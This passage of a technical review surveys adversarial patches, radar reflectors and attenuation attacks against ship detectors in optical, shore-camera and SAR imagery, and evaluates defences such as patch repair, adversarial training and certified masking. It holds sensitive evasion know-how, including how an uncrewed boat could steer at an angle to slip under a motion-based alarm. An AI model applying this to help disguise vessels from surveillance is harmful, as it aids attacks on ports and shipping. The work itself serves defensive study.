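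These results show that networks that classify ships in overhead images can be very fragile. However, the attack altered the whole image, by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, so it wasn't a patch and a crew couldn't paint it on a deck. The ASR also counts every wrong label as a success, so it doesn't measure how many warships ended up with a civilian label.

*Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters* (2024) comes closer to the attacker's real aim. It describes targeted attacks on detectors in overhead images that change an object's label to a chosen class while moving its box as little as possible. The experiments covered eleven detectors on DIOR and DOTA and extended to oriented boxes and targeted patches. But both datasets have only one class for ships, so an attack can make a detector label a ship as a vehicle or a bridge, but not a warship as a cargo vessel. An analyst would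 probably notice if an object in the open sea were labeled a bridge.

### Frigates labelled as civilian ships

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) studied this problem for naval vessels in 2019 and 2020, using photographs of ships taken from the side or at an angle. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (2019), Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues trained a classifier to label vessels as military or civilian. They then used it to train a second network that generated patterns to overlay on parts of the ships. They report that the patterns were very effective against the original classifier.

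The second network was a generative adversarial network (GAN). In an ordinary GAN, one network produces images, another scores them, and both improve through training. In Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, the scoring network was a ship classifier with fixed weights, so only the generator was trained. The procedure resembles ordinary patch optimisation, except that it adjusts the network that produces the pattern instead of the pixels themselves.

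For this later study, the researchers marked an area on the ship by hand in each of 500 frigate images. They gave the pattern soft edges and 90% opacity to make it look painted on. When they put pieces of cruise ship or a chequerboard in the same areas instead, every classifier still confidently labelled the frigates as military, so covering part of the ship was not enough to change the label.

The classifiers were ResNets, a standard family of image networks, in several sizes. One group was trained on 93,000 images of many kinds of military and civilian vessels, and the other on 3,600 images of only frigates and cruise ships. The researchers tested each pattern on six frigate images.

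A pattern computed on the smallest frigate–cruise-ship classifier made that classifier label five of the six frigates as civilian. It fooled the next larger classifier trained on the same images only once, and had no effect on the three classifiers trained on the wider set. The pattern computed on a classifier trained on the wider set easily fooled that classifier, and made the frigate–cruise-ship classifier of the same size mislabel one of the six frigates. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the difference, since the wider set included the narrower one. This is only weak evidence, because each test used six images and a single frigate changes the result by 17 percentage points.

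The researchers also trained a generator against four classifiers together. Each classifier then labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian, but none mislabelled all six. The paper describes the aim as making the classifiers less confident, not fooling them completely. But the target was a military score below 25%, which with two classes means a civilian score above 75% and therefore a wrong label. The result gives no evidence that the pattern transfers to other classifiers, because the researchers tested it only on the four used to compute it.

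Having only two classes made the attack easier in one respect. Any misclassified frigate is labelled "civilian", so a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one. With 42 classes, the same pattern might have made the detector label the frigate a destroyer.

Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, found that the more they degraded the patterns, the harder it became to fool the classifier. Noise and clutter weakened the patterns less than a loss of contrast or resolution did. Early results suggested that applying such degradation while training the generator could make the patterns more robust. The FFI studies are now six or seven years old and cover only one family of classifiers, but their finding about contrast and resolution matters for satellites, because haze reduces contrast and distance reduces resolution.

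### Hull patches on uncrewed boats

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied the newer problem of uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) that approach a port disguised as ordinary boats. Boats used in attacks on shipping in the Red Sea have already carried dummies that made them resemble crewed fishing craft. Reifschneider examined whether a patch on the hull could have the same effect on a shore camera without changing the boat's shape.

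Reifschneider trained three detectors on 25,262 images of vessels, including 261 of USVs. He computed the patches on two YOLO11 networks, one small and one large, and kept the third detector, the transformer RT-DETR, for testing. Without patches, the detectors found 91–96% of the USVs in the shore images and classified 84–96% correctly.

The patch was a square on the lower hull, about 35% as wide as the shorter side of the boat's bounding box. One version of the loss trained the patch to lower the true class score until the detector no longer found the boat. The other trained it to lower that score while raising the score of a chosen harmless class, such as a fishing boat. All attacks were digital.

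| Patch computed on | Tested on | USVs hidden | Relabelled as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO11 | same network | 18% (6 of 33) | none |
| Large YOLO11 | same network | 23% (8 of 35) | none |
| One YOLO11 size | the other size | 18–29% | none |
| YOLO11 | RT-DETR | 5–8% | none |

The effect did not clearly differ between sizes of YOLO11, but most of it was lost on RT-DETR. On samples this small, 5–8% is only two or three boats. The study reports no control with a noise patch, so some of the boats may have gone undetected because the patch covered part of the hull.

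None of the 420 attempts produced a harmless label. But those attempts reused the same few dozen images. For any single setting with about 35 boats, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. Reifschneider cites an experiment by Shapira and colleagues (2022) in which a patch made a detector label cars as buses in over 90% of digital and physical trials. That experiment used the same loss, so relabelling is possible in principle.

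Reifschneider suggests that smaller targets, scarcer training data, or different detectors and viewing conditions could explain the contrast. The training data look like a strong candidate. There were few labelled fishing boats, and recreational speedboats had their own label only in images taken from other vessels, not from the shore. The detectors may have learned these classes too poorly in shore views for a patch to trigger them. The USV images came from a separate collection of web and video frames, so the detectors may also have relied partly on the style of those images, which a patch on the hull cannot change. Neither explanation has been tested.

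### Why boats hidden by weather don't count

Reifschneider simulated seven changes in viewing conditions, including glare, spray, motion blur and a rough sea, at up to four levels of severity. At the highest levels, some of these changes hid boats from the detector even without a patch. Counting those boats as successful attacks would overstate the patch's effect.

Suppose a detector finds 35 boats in clear images and heavy spray alone hides ten of them. With patches added, it misses those ten and five more. The raw success rate is 15 out of 35, or 43%. But the patches themselves hid only five of the remaining 25 boats, so their own rate is 20%. Reifschneider uses this second kind of rate for the results above.

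Even with this correction, the patch hid a larger share of boats in severe glare or spray, by up to 22 percentage points. Bad conditions can therefore help a patch by making the detector less certain to begin with. Tests on satellite images would need the same correction for haze and thin cloud.

### Comparing class with motion

If a port has radar as well as a camera, the radar still tracks a boat hidden from the camera, and a simple check can raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. A boat mislabeled as a yacht passes this check, so a wrong label is more useful to the attacker than a missed detection.

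Reifschneider's defence compares the label with how the boat moves. For each class, it sets limits on speed and closing rate, the speed at which the boat approaches the protected site. The limits for recreational craft are 21.9 and 10.9 knots. He set the limits using a week of AIS tracks from the United States coast in place of radar data. To simulate attacks, he kept the first part of a real boat's approach and replaced the rest with a run towards the site.

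When boats labelled as recreational began a direct run within 4 nautical miles at 15–20 knots, the closing-rate check flagged 94–95% of them and the speed check about 12%. An attacker can lower the closing rate by steering at an angle. A boat travelling at 20 knots, 60 degrees off the direct line, closes at 10 knots (20 × cos 60°) and stays below both limits. At 30 knots and 70 degrees, it closes at about the same rate, but the speed check flags it 99% of the time.

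The boat needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from 6 nautical miles out if it stays below the closing-rate limit. It can still turn towards the site at the last moment. When the 20-knot boat turned at 1 nautical mile, the median warning was only half a minute. The two checks together also flagged 4.9% of harmless encounters, and 12.3% of those with recreational craft.

The camera's label contributes less to these results than one would expect from the defence's design. With one shared limit for all classes, the closing-rate check still flagged 90–91% of the direct runs at 15–20 knots. Reifschneider also did not test the checks on a boat with a patch, but assumed that the camera had assigned a harmless label. The results come from simulation, and the defence has not yet been tested with real radar.

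### From side views to overhead images

The FFI and USV experiments used views from the sea or shore, so they can support conclusions about satellite images only indirectly. The finding most likely to apply to satellite images is the general one, that a network can be made to confuse two classes. An overhead view does not prevent this, and Liu, Wang and colleagues changed the labels of ships seen from above.

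The patterns don't carry over to overhead images, because the side of a hull can't be seen from directly above and the network has to rely on the deck. *IFShip* (2024), which classifies ships in overhead images into eight military and eight civilian types, uses features such as deck equipment and aircraft. An attacker would have to compute a new pattern on overhead images and fit it among the deck equipment.

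It is less clear whether a deck patch could influence a classifier more than the rest of the ship does. A patch can't change the ship's length or the outline of its bow, and software can measure the length if it knows the ground sample distance. But a classifier doesn't necessarily use this information. Liu, Wang and colleagues resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, as is common, and this can remove the difference in scale between a patrol boat and a tanker. A patch might therefore fool the classifier even when measuring the ship would reveal the error.

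Class-changing patches are mainly a concern in high-resolution imagery. At 10 m per pixel, a 130 m frigate is only 13 pixels long, so it is hard to tell from a small cargo ship even without a patch. The FFI results suggest that the patches would weaken as resolution and contrast fell, though the point at which they would stop working depends on the pattern and the classifier.

The failure to relabel any USV doesn't show that larger ships are safe either. Those boats were small, the harmless classes had few suitable examples, and the camera was on the shore. A frigate in a high-resolution satellite image gives the attacker more pixels to work with. But the classes most similar to a frigate are other warships, so an arbitrary misclassification is easier to cause than a useful one.

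The motion check also needs a track, which a single satellite image doesn't provide. AIS could supply one, but the crew controls the transponder and can switch it off or enter a false ship type. An independent radar track or a series of images would be better evidence.

Researchers could test this directly with existing images from FGSD and FGSCR-42. They could paste a deck patch onto the warships, use a noise patch of the same size as a control, and count separately the ships that the detector misses, those it gives another military label, and those it labels civilian.

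## Patches against ship detection in radar images

Optical satellites cannot see ships at night or under thick cloud, so surveillance services then rely on synthetic aperture radar (SAR). *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) counts 7 commercial SAR satellites in orbit for Capella Space and 48 for ICEYE in June 2025. A coloured deck patch does nothing against these satellites because they do not record colour.

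To fool a ship detector that uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an attacker would have to change the ship's radar echo. In April 2026, three researchers at Fudan University published a patch meant to do this, but they tested it only on image files. Most other attacks on SAR software target networks that identify military vehicles, and they were also tested only in simulation.

### How SAR forms an image

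A SAR sensor sends out microwave pulses as it moves along its path and records their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it. If one object is 15 m farther away than another, its echo arrives 100 nanoseconds later. The sensor's distance to each point on the ground changes slightly from pulse to pulse, in a way that depends on where the point lies along the path. Software uses these changes to line up the echoes from each point and add them together, as if one very long antenna had recorded them. The brightness of a pixel is the strength of the combined echo.

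The detail in the image does not depend on a lens. In the direction of the beam, the smallest distance that the radar can resolve is

$$\Delta r=\frac{c}{2B}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in each pulse. The radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulated has a bandwidth of 591 MHz, which gives about 25 cm. Its wavelength is about 3 cm.

A layer of ink is far thinner than the radar's wavelength, and ordinary pigments hardly affect microwaves, so a red square and a white square on the same panel return almost the same echo. A metal panel or conductive ink could change the echo, but the colours would not matter.

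An object's brightness in a radar image depends heavily on its shape. A flat steel plate tilted away from the radar reflects the pulse elsewhere, like a mirror, and looks dark. Three plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, form a corner reflector, which sends the pulse back the way it came and produces a bright spot. Ships have many such corners between decks, bulkheads and cranes, while calm water reflects most of the pulse away from the radar, so ships usually appear as bright shapes on a dark sea.

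Material and angle also affect brightness. Metal reflects microwaves well, while some coatings absorb them. In an example from Lemeire and colleagues, a corner reflector showed up only from directions within a 90-degree range, and was brightest near the middle and fainter towards the edges.

An attacker who adds a reflector cannot set the value of each pixel, as one who pastes in a digital patch can. The imaging process spreads a single object's echo into neighbouring pixels, an effect known as side lobes. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) simulated added objects in 88-by-88-pixel images and found that 99% of the energy from one object covered about 50 pixels on average.

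### The Adversarial Attenuation Patch

The April 2026 study is Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*. The patch in it makes part of the ship darker. An ordinary patch replaces the pixels it covers, which looks out of place on a bright radar target. The attenuation patch is subtracted from them:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x-M\odot\delta$$

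As before, $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the patch and the mask $M$ is 1 where the patch lies. Some of the ship's structure therefore remains visible under the patch.

Zhang and colleagues also limit how much the patch subtracts. They measure the mean brightness $E_x$ of the area the patch will cover and multiply it by a factor $\tau$. After each update, they shift the patch so that its mean equals $\tau E_x$, then clip any value more than two standard deviations from that mean. For example, if the area has a mean brightness of 120, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the patch has a standard deviation of 10, the patch subtracts between 40 and 80 from each pixel. A pixel of 150 would then drop to between 70 and 110. The paper does not give the value of $\tau$, so readers cannot tell how much darker the ships became.

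The images come from the SAR-Ship-Dataset and measure 256 by 256 pixels. Zhang and colleagues report that the dataset contains 39,729 ships. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training*, count 59,535 ships in 43,819 images from the Gaofen-3 and Sentinel-1 satellites, so the two studies may have used different versions.

Zhang and colleagues computed the patch with full access to a YOLOv5-M detector, using random cropping, rotation and brightness changes. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen images and compared it with three older methods. The second mAP column averages the score over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also reflects how closely the boxes fit.

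| Attack | mAP, IoU 0.5 (%) | mAP, IoU 0.5–0.95 (%) | Ships missed (%) | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 69.1 | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| DPatch | 90.4 | 65.8 | 6.5 | 0.05 |
| Lee and Kolter's method | 92.2 | 67.5 | 8.7 | 0.14 |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 64.0 | 48.8 | 30.4 | 0.67 |
| Attenuation patch | 37.2 | 16.2 | 41.3 | 1.02 |

The paper's text gives the clean mAP as 96.7% instead of 97.9%, which makes little difference. The patch clearly makes the detector less accurate, but the detector still finds most of the ships. It also produces about one false alarm per image, compared with one in every 23 images without an attack. An operator would probably notice the extra boxes.

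Some missed ships may still have a box nearby, because a box that the patch shifts too far counts as both a missed ship and a false alarm. The stricter mAP fell by a larger proportion than the ordinary one, which suggests that many of the remaining boxes fit poorly.

The comparison with the older methods is uneven. Zhang and colleagues used the correct labels to place the attenuation patch on the ships and set its size, but placed the other patches at random. Those patches covered 15% or 22% of the image but could easily miss a ship. The sample of 100 images is also small. Li and colleagues' count implies an average of 1.36 ships per image, so the sample would contain about 136 ships, and the lead over Brown and colleagues' method amounts to about 15 ships.

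The most important omission is a control that darkens the ship without a computed pattern. Darkening alone makes a ship harder to detect, and subtracting a uniform value equal to the pattern's mean would show how much of the effect it causes. Without this control, it is unclear whether the 41.3% comes mostly from the pattern or from the darkening.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues ran the altered images through two larger versions of YOLOv5 and three sizes of YOLO11. They report that the attack transferred well, but show only mAP, not missed ships or false alarms. All five detectors belong to the YOLO family, so this was an easy test of transfer, like the one on optical images.

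It is also unclear whether the same patch was used for all ships. The optimisation formula averages over many images, but the text describes a patch for each input image. An attacker at sea cannot see the satellite's image in advance, so a patch that depended on it would be much less useful.

### What a transmitter on the ship would have to do

Zhang and colleagues call the patch physically realisable because its location and strength are limited. They envisage a transmitter whose signal mixes with the ship's echo, so that the radar's processing produces the darker pattern. They wrote an equation for this process but did not simulate the signals, build a transmitter or take radar measurements.

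Darkening a ship in this way is harder than subtracting numbers from an image. The transmitted signal adds to the echo as a wave, so the result depends on how the peaks of the two waves line up. An echo with a strength of 1 and a jamming signal with a strength of 0.5 combine to give 0.5 if the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other, about 1.12 if the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart, and 1.5 if the peaks coincide. A transmitter that cannot control this alignment would on average make the ship brighter.

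At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, an error of about 8 mm in the line-of-sight distance between the transmitter and the reflecting part of the ship turns full cancellation into full reinforcement. For Sentinel-1, whose wavelength is about 5.5 cm, the figure is 14 mm. A roll of a twentieth of a degree moves a point 10 m above the transmitter by about 9 mm. The limits on location and strength do not address this problem, so a "physically realisable" attack is still more an aim than a result.

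Barrage jamming, the much simpler technique that inspired the patch, floods the radar with noise to mask whatever lies in an area. It works against both human analysts and software, but it leaves an obvious disturbance in the image. The attenuation patch would leave a dimmer ship that an analyst might still recognise, and its pattern would affect only a neural network.

A radar can be jammed without a transmitter, by reflecting or absorbing its signal to degrade its performance. Lemeire and colleagues call this "passive jamming" and include corner reflectors among its methods. Such an attack is adversarial when the attacker uses a neural network to decide where to put the reflectors.

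### Reflectors and coatings on vehicles

Work on reflectors developed mainly through tests on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military ground vehicles from the 1990s. Each image contains one vehicle. A classifier has to choose among ten types, such as tanks, trucks and rocket launchers, and cannot answer that no vehicle is present. A successful attack in these tests therefore makes the classifier mislabel the vehicle but does not hide it.

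Peng and colleagues added simulated scatterers, objects that return an echo, to radar images and optimised properties such as their position, brightness, length and orientation. Across eight classifiers, one scatterer caused a wrong label in 53.7% of images on average, and three did so in 87.2%. The average for three scatterers fell to 25.7% when they tested the images on classifiers other than the one used to optimise the scatterers.

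Some of these scatterers lay in the vehicle's radar shadow, the dark area behind it. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, point out that this would not work in practice because little of the radar signal reaches that area. They restricted the scatterers to the vehicle itself, where they would also move with it. When they discarded all scatterers off the vehicle, their method had a higher success rate than Peng and colleagues' method on nine classifiers. The same restriction would suit a moving ship.

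Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, changed the vehicle's surface instead of adding objects. They used a simulator to reduce how strongly each part of a three-dimensional model reflected and scattered the radar signal, which made the vehicle look more like its surroundings. This is the vehicle attack closest to the attenuation patch, and a coating would not need a transmitter.

The results varied widely between vehicles. One classifier's accuracy on the T-72 tank fell from 100% to 16.67%, but its accuracy on the BTR-60 armoured carrier stayed at 100%. The results also varied with viewing angle. Averaged over ten classifiers, the attack on the T-72 succeeded in 84.17% of images taken from the most favourable 60-degree range of directions and in 48.00% of those taken from the least favourable. A ship's crew would face the same uncertainty, because the satellite's direction relative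 to the ship changes from pass to pass.

Lemeire and colleagues addressed this by optimising the reflectors for many viewing directions at once. They placed four corner reflectors with 30 cm edges on and around the vehicle and pointed them 90 degrees apart, so that at least one was always visible. The classifier mislabelled 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly, but only 7.4% when the reflectors had random positions and tilts. Most of the effect therefore comes from the computed arrangement, not just from the extra bright spots. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight.

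These rates depend on how bright the reflectors are assumed to be. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues set the peak of each reflector to half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. A 30 cm reflector would probably make less difference on a large ship, which returns a much stronger echo than a tank. The simulated radar was also only 4.5 to 5 km away and produced images with 0.3 m pixels, conditions that fit an aircraft better than a satellite.

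Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system and that all evaluations so far are simulations. Recent work still focuses on recognition. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), for example, warps radar images to mislead target classifiers.

Success on vehicles is weak evidence that reflectors could hide a ship. A bright spot may change a vehicle's label, but it could make a ship on a dark sea easier to find. This is especially likely with older ship detectors that use a constant false alarm rate. According to Li and colleagues, these model image brightness, calculate a threshold from the accepted false alarm rate and flag brighter pixels as ships. Reflectors would be more useful for changing the apparent type of a ship already detected.

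### Training SAR ship detectors on attacked images

Two studies trained SAR ship detectors on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Both used faint changes to the whole image, not patches.

In *SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested an attack on SSDD, a collection of 1,160 SAR images with 2,456 ships. The attack repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the detector's error. It also draws several samples of faint random noise and keeps the one that increases the error most. The attack cut the detector's mAP from 97.88% to 11.86%, while ordinary random noise cut it only to 93.58%.

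After training on attacked images, the detector reached 96.82%. It is unclear from the paper whether Gao and colleagues computed new attacks against the retrained detector. If they reused images computed against the old one, the result would overstate the protection, because a real attacker could adapt to the retrained detector.

They do not report a separate score for this retrained detector on clean images. In another experiment, they trained on half of the data and tested on held-out clean images. Adversarial training raised mAP on these images from 79.02% to 84.58%. Training on a simpler one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 79.03%, so the choice of attack appears to matter.

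Li and colleagues used adversarial training mainly to get more out of scarce radar data. Their method looks for the detector weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\varepsilon\in S}L(\theta,x+\varepsilon,y)\Big]$$

Here $y$ stands for the correct labels of image $x$, and $L$ is the detector's error. The first term is the error on the clean image, and the second is the error after the most harmful change $\varepsilon$ in a set $S$ of small changes. The detector therefore learns from both versions of each image.

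Li and colleagues tested four detectors on clean images from three datasets. Compared with each detector's usual training, average AP rose from 89% to 93% on SSDD, from 85% to 93% on the SAR-Ship-Dataset and from 74% to 89% on AIR-SARShip. Much of the AIR-SARShip gain came from YOLOv3, which improved from 46% to 73%, and the dataset has only 21 large images.

To avoid losing accuracy on clean images, Li and colleagues modified batch normalisation, the step in which a network rescales its features using statistics from the training images. They kept separate statistics for clean and attacked images, and used only the clean statistics after training. This improved AP on clean images by one to three points over plain adversarial training. It may also make the detector less robust, since attacked images would be rescaled with statistics meant for clean ones. They did not test their detectors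 under attack, so their results do not show whether the method protects against patches.

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether protection against faint changes also works against local ones. They trained the same vehicle classifier in three ways: normally, on images with each pixel changed by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, and on images with added scatterers. The table shows the accuracy of each version in per cent.

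| Test images | Normal training | Trained on faint changes | Trained on scatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| Faint change to every pixel | 41.9 | 86.5 | 13.4 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |

Training on faint changes more than doubled accuracy against them but gave almost no protection against scatterers. Training on scatterers helped against scatterers but made the classifier more vulnerable to faint changes. Each kind of training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. The experiment used one small classifier, vehicles instead of ships and simulated scatterers, so the figures may not carry over to ship detectors. Still, the protection that Gao and colleagues report against faint noise does not imply protection against an attenuation patch, which can remove a large share of a ship's brightness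 in one place.

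## Defences and how they have been tested

Shrestha and colleagues sort defences against patches into four types. Some find the patch and repair the image, some retrain the detector, some mask parts of the image in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee, and some filter the whole image before it reaches the detector. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any of them against patches on ships in optical satellite or aerial images. The evidence comes from tests on cars, aircraft and everyday photographs.

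### Finding and repairing the patch

A defence of this kind marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, blanks them out or replaces them with an estimate of what lies underneath, and passes the new image to the detector. The detector itself stays the same, which suits an agency that has bought it from a supplier.

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, built a network to repair drone images of vehicles. They pasted photographs of ordinary textures onto the vehicles and trained the network to restore the original image. The training included no adversarial patches, so the network doesn't depend on a particular attack or detector. They tested it with seven detectors, using patches that covered 20% of each vehicle's bounding box. The table shows the average ASR in per cent. The values after repair for grey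 and noise patches are calculated from the relative reductions the paper reports.

| Patch | No defence | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 53 | about 46 |
| Random noise | 55 | about 43 |
| Computed | 84 | 59 |

After repair, the computed patch hides only slightly more vehicles than noise does without any defence. The network therefore seems to remove most of the pattern's effect, but much less of the effect of covering part of the vehicle.

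The attacker computed the patches against the detectors alone, so the test does not show how well the defence works against patches designed with the repair network in mind. The paper also gives no score for clean images that have passed through the network, so it is unclear how many detections the repair removes when there is no patch. For a physical test, Pathak and colleagues put printed patches on 1:50 toy vehicles and photographed them from heights equivalent to about 15 to 90 m. They show one image in which the repair made a hidden vehicle detectable again, but they give no success rate. They also warn that patterns unlike the training textures would probably escape the defence.

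### What masking does to a small ship

The simplest repair is to black out the patch in the image. This removes the pattern but also hides part of the ship. The blacked-out area is usually larger than the patch because the software can't find the patch's edge exactly. The table assumes a margin of three pixels on every side and compares a 150 m by 20 m ship carrying a 14 m patch with a 30 m by 7 m boat carrying a 5 m patch.

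| | Ship at 0.5 m per pixel | Boat at 0.5 m per pixel | Boat at 1.5 m per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, in pixels | 300 × 40 | 60 × 14 | 20 × 5 |
| Share of hull under the patch | 7% | 12% | 12% |
| Share of hull under the mask | 10% | 27% | 47% |

The margin hardly matters for the large ship, but at 1.5 m per pixel the mask removes nearly half the boat. If the boat scored 0.80 without a patch and 0.10 with one, masking might raise the score only to 0.20, still below a threshold of 0.25. These scores are invented, but Pathak and colleagues did find masking insufficient when they trained a version of their network that only masked patches. *ARMOR* shows a similar failure for PAD, a patch finder described below. PAD correctly masked the patch on one car, but the detector still missed the car.

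The noise controls from earlier experiments give a rough idea of the loss. A perfect mask turns a computed patch into a plain one, so the objects that noise hides would probably stay hidden. Noise hid only 7% to 11% of the ships in HRSC2016, compared with 55% of the objects in the drone images. Masking may therefore work quite well for large ships at fine resolution. But the HRSC2016 experiment left out the smallest ships, whose detection a mask would harm most.

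### Would a patch finder recognise a new patch?

A patch finder can be useful even if it can't restore the ship's detection, because an alert about a possible patch is a reason to check the image. Van Etten tested this idea in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, working for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. He took ten patches from published papers and pasted them at random sizes and positions into 1,667 image chips from RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. He then trained a detector, YOLTv4, to find the patches, using 80% of the chips for training and the rest for validation.

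The finder reached an F1 score of 0.999 on a separate set of 1,029 images. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so a score this high means the finder missed almost no patches and raised almost no false alarms. Van Etten concludes that such patches are easy to detect and questions whether they count as camouflage.

The finder had a separate class for each of the ten patches and was tested on the same ten, so its score shows only that a network can learn to recognise ten known pictures in new surroundings. An attacker who starts the optimisation from different random pixels, or attacks a different detector, gets a new picture, which the test did not cover. A better test would train the finder on eight patches and test it on the other two. Van Etten left "stealthy" patches for later work, so the test also provides no evidence about patterns that resemble hatches, cargo or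 rust.

The rarity of real patches also makes false alarms a problem. If a patch detector raised a false alarm on one image chip in 1,000, and one chip in 100,000 contained a real patch, analysts would get about 100 false alarms for every real patch. A test set with many patches can't show whether the false alarm rate is low enough for routine use.

Some newer patch-finding defences don't learn particular patches, so they may detect ones they haven't seen before. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for areas that don't fit the content around them and whose image quality differs from that of the rest of the picture. It reports improvements over earlier defences on noise, printable and natural-looking patches. But *ARMOR* found PAD of limited use against smooth patches on cars seen from above. In one example image, PAD located only one of two patches. *ARMOR* suggests that construction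 sites and other cluttered areas made the patches look more normal. A ship's deck or a container terminal could cause the same difficulty.

A patch detector like Van Etten's would probably recognise some new patches that share the garish colours of the old ones, but there is no basis for expecting a score of 0.999 on them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes the shortage of patch datasets as a significant obstacle to developing defences, and there appears to be no such dataset for ships.

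### Hardening the detector by training

A defender can train the detector to cope with patches instead of changing the image. This adds no processing once the detector is in use. Ad-YOLO, for example, trains the detector to recognise patches as a separate class of object.

*ARMOR* describes a defence that needs only a few hundred labelled images. The researchers first train the detector normally on local images. They then paint everything outside the labelled boxes black and put a patch of random noise in the middle of each car, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself and ignore an unfamiliar square on its roof. In the last stage, they mix the original backgrounds back in. The table shows the average confidence that YOLOv3 assigned to the cars at each stage. The researchers computed the transferred patch against the detector before any local training, and the patch in the last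 column against the detector being tested.

| Training | No patch | Transferred patch | Patch computed against this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Noise patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Black backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Original backgrounds mixed in | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The black backgrounds provide most of the protection, but on their own they caused many false alarms, and AP on clean images fell to 64%. The last stage restored AP to 100%.

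The detector may have missed some cars even with an average confidence of 0.62. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of the cars would have scored below 0.5. The printed version of the transferred patch gave similar results to the pasted one. The average confidence was 0.75 with the defence and 0.38 with ordinary training.

The setting was also easy, because the 780 training images and 63 test images all came from one fixed camera above a side street. A ship detector has to work in harbours that were not in its training images. In a test with toy cars and motion blur, the hardened detector's confidence on clean images dropped to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a detector trained in the ordinary way. A satellite service would have to check for a similar loss of confidence with haze or a new sensor. The black backgrounds may also help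 less with ships, because an upright box around a diagonal hull contains mostly water or quay, which this method would leave visible.

Choosing a different detector does not remove the need to harden it. When Mei and colleagues ranked undefended detectors on DOTA images, a different one came first against each of four patch attacks. Good performance in bad weather also does not guarantee robustness to patches. YOLOv5 ranked first on clean images and under six of seven natural disturbances, including fog, rain and snow, but was not among the top five when the patches lay beside the targets.

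### Certified masking

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits, whatever its pattern, can hide a particular object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a proof by hiding large parts of the image from the detector. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, blacking out a different side each time. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of these two masked images contains no patch pixels, so the attacker can't influence the boxes that the detector draws there.

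The same object usually appears in several of the masked images, so the software has to remove duplicates. It deletes a box $b_m$ from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than a share $\tau$ of it. An attacker might try to exploit this by creating a false box that gets $b_m$ deleted. But the false box would have to cover most of $b_m$, so it would itself mark part of the object. The proof needs a box that satisfies

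$$\frac{\tau|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{\mathrm{gt}}|}{|b_{\mathrm{gt}}|}>T$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the correct box, the vertical bars denote area, and $b_m\setminus b_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the correct box. If such a box exists for every permitted patch position, the final output always contains a box with the right label that covers more than a fraction $T$ of the object.

For example, a ship of 300 by 40 pixels might lie horizontally in a 512-pixel tile, with lines every 64 pixels and $\tau$ set to 0.8. A patch 40 pixels square spans the full width of the deck. When the patch is near one end of the ship, a line just beyond it might leave 208 pixels of the hull visible. If the detector draws an exact box around that piece, the left side of the formula is 0.8 × 208/300, or 0.55. When the patch is amidships, the best line might leave only 92 pixels, which gives 0.25.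 The ship would then have a guarantee for a $T$ of 0.2 but not for 0.5, and only if the detector can recognise a ship from less than a third of its hull.

The defence uses the same lines for every image and needs no information about the patch to run. To certify an object, however, Xiang and colleagues have to check every position of a patch of a stated shape and size, such as a square covering 1% or 2% of the image. In a 512-pixel tile at 0.5 m per pixel, these squares would be about 26 and 36 m wide. Either could cover a 15 m boat completely, so no guarantee is possible for that boat. A patch larger than the stated size can leave too little of a ship visible on either side of any line.

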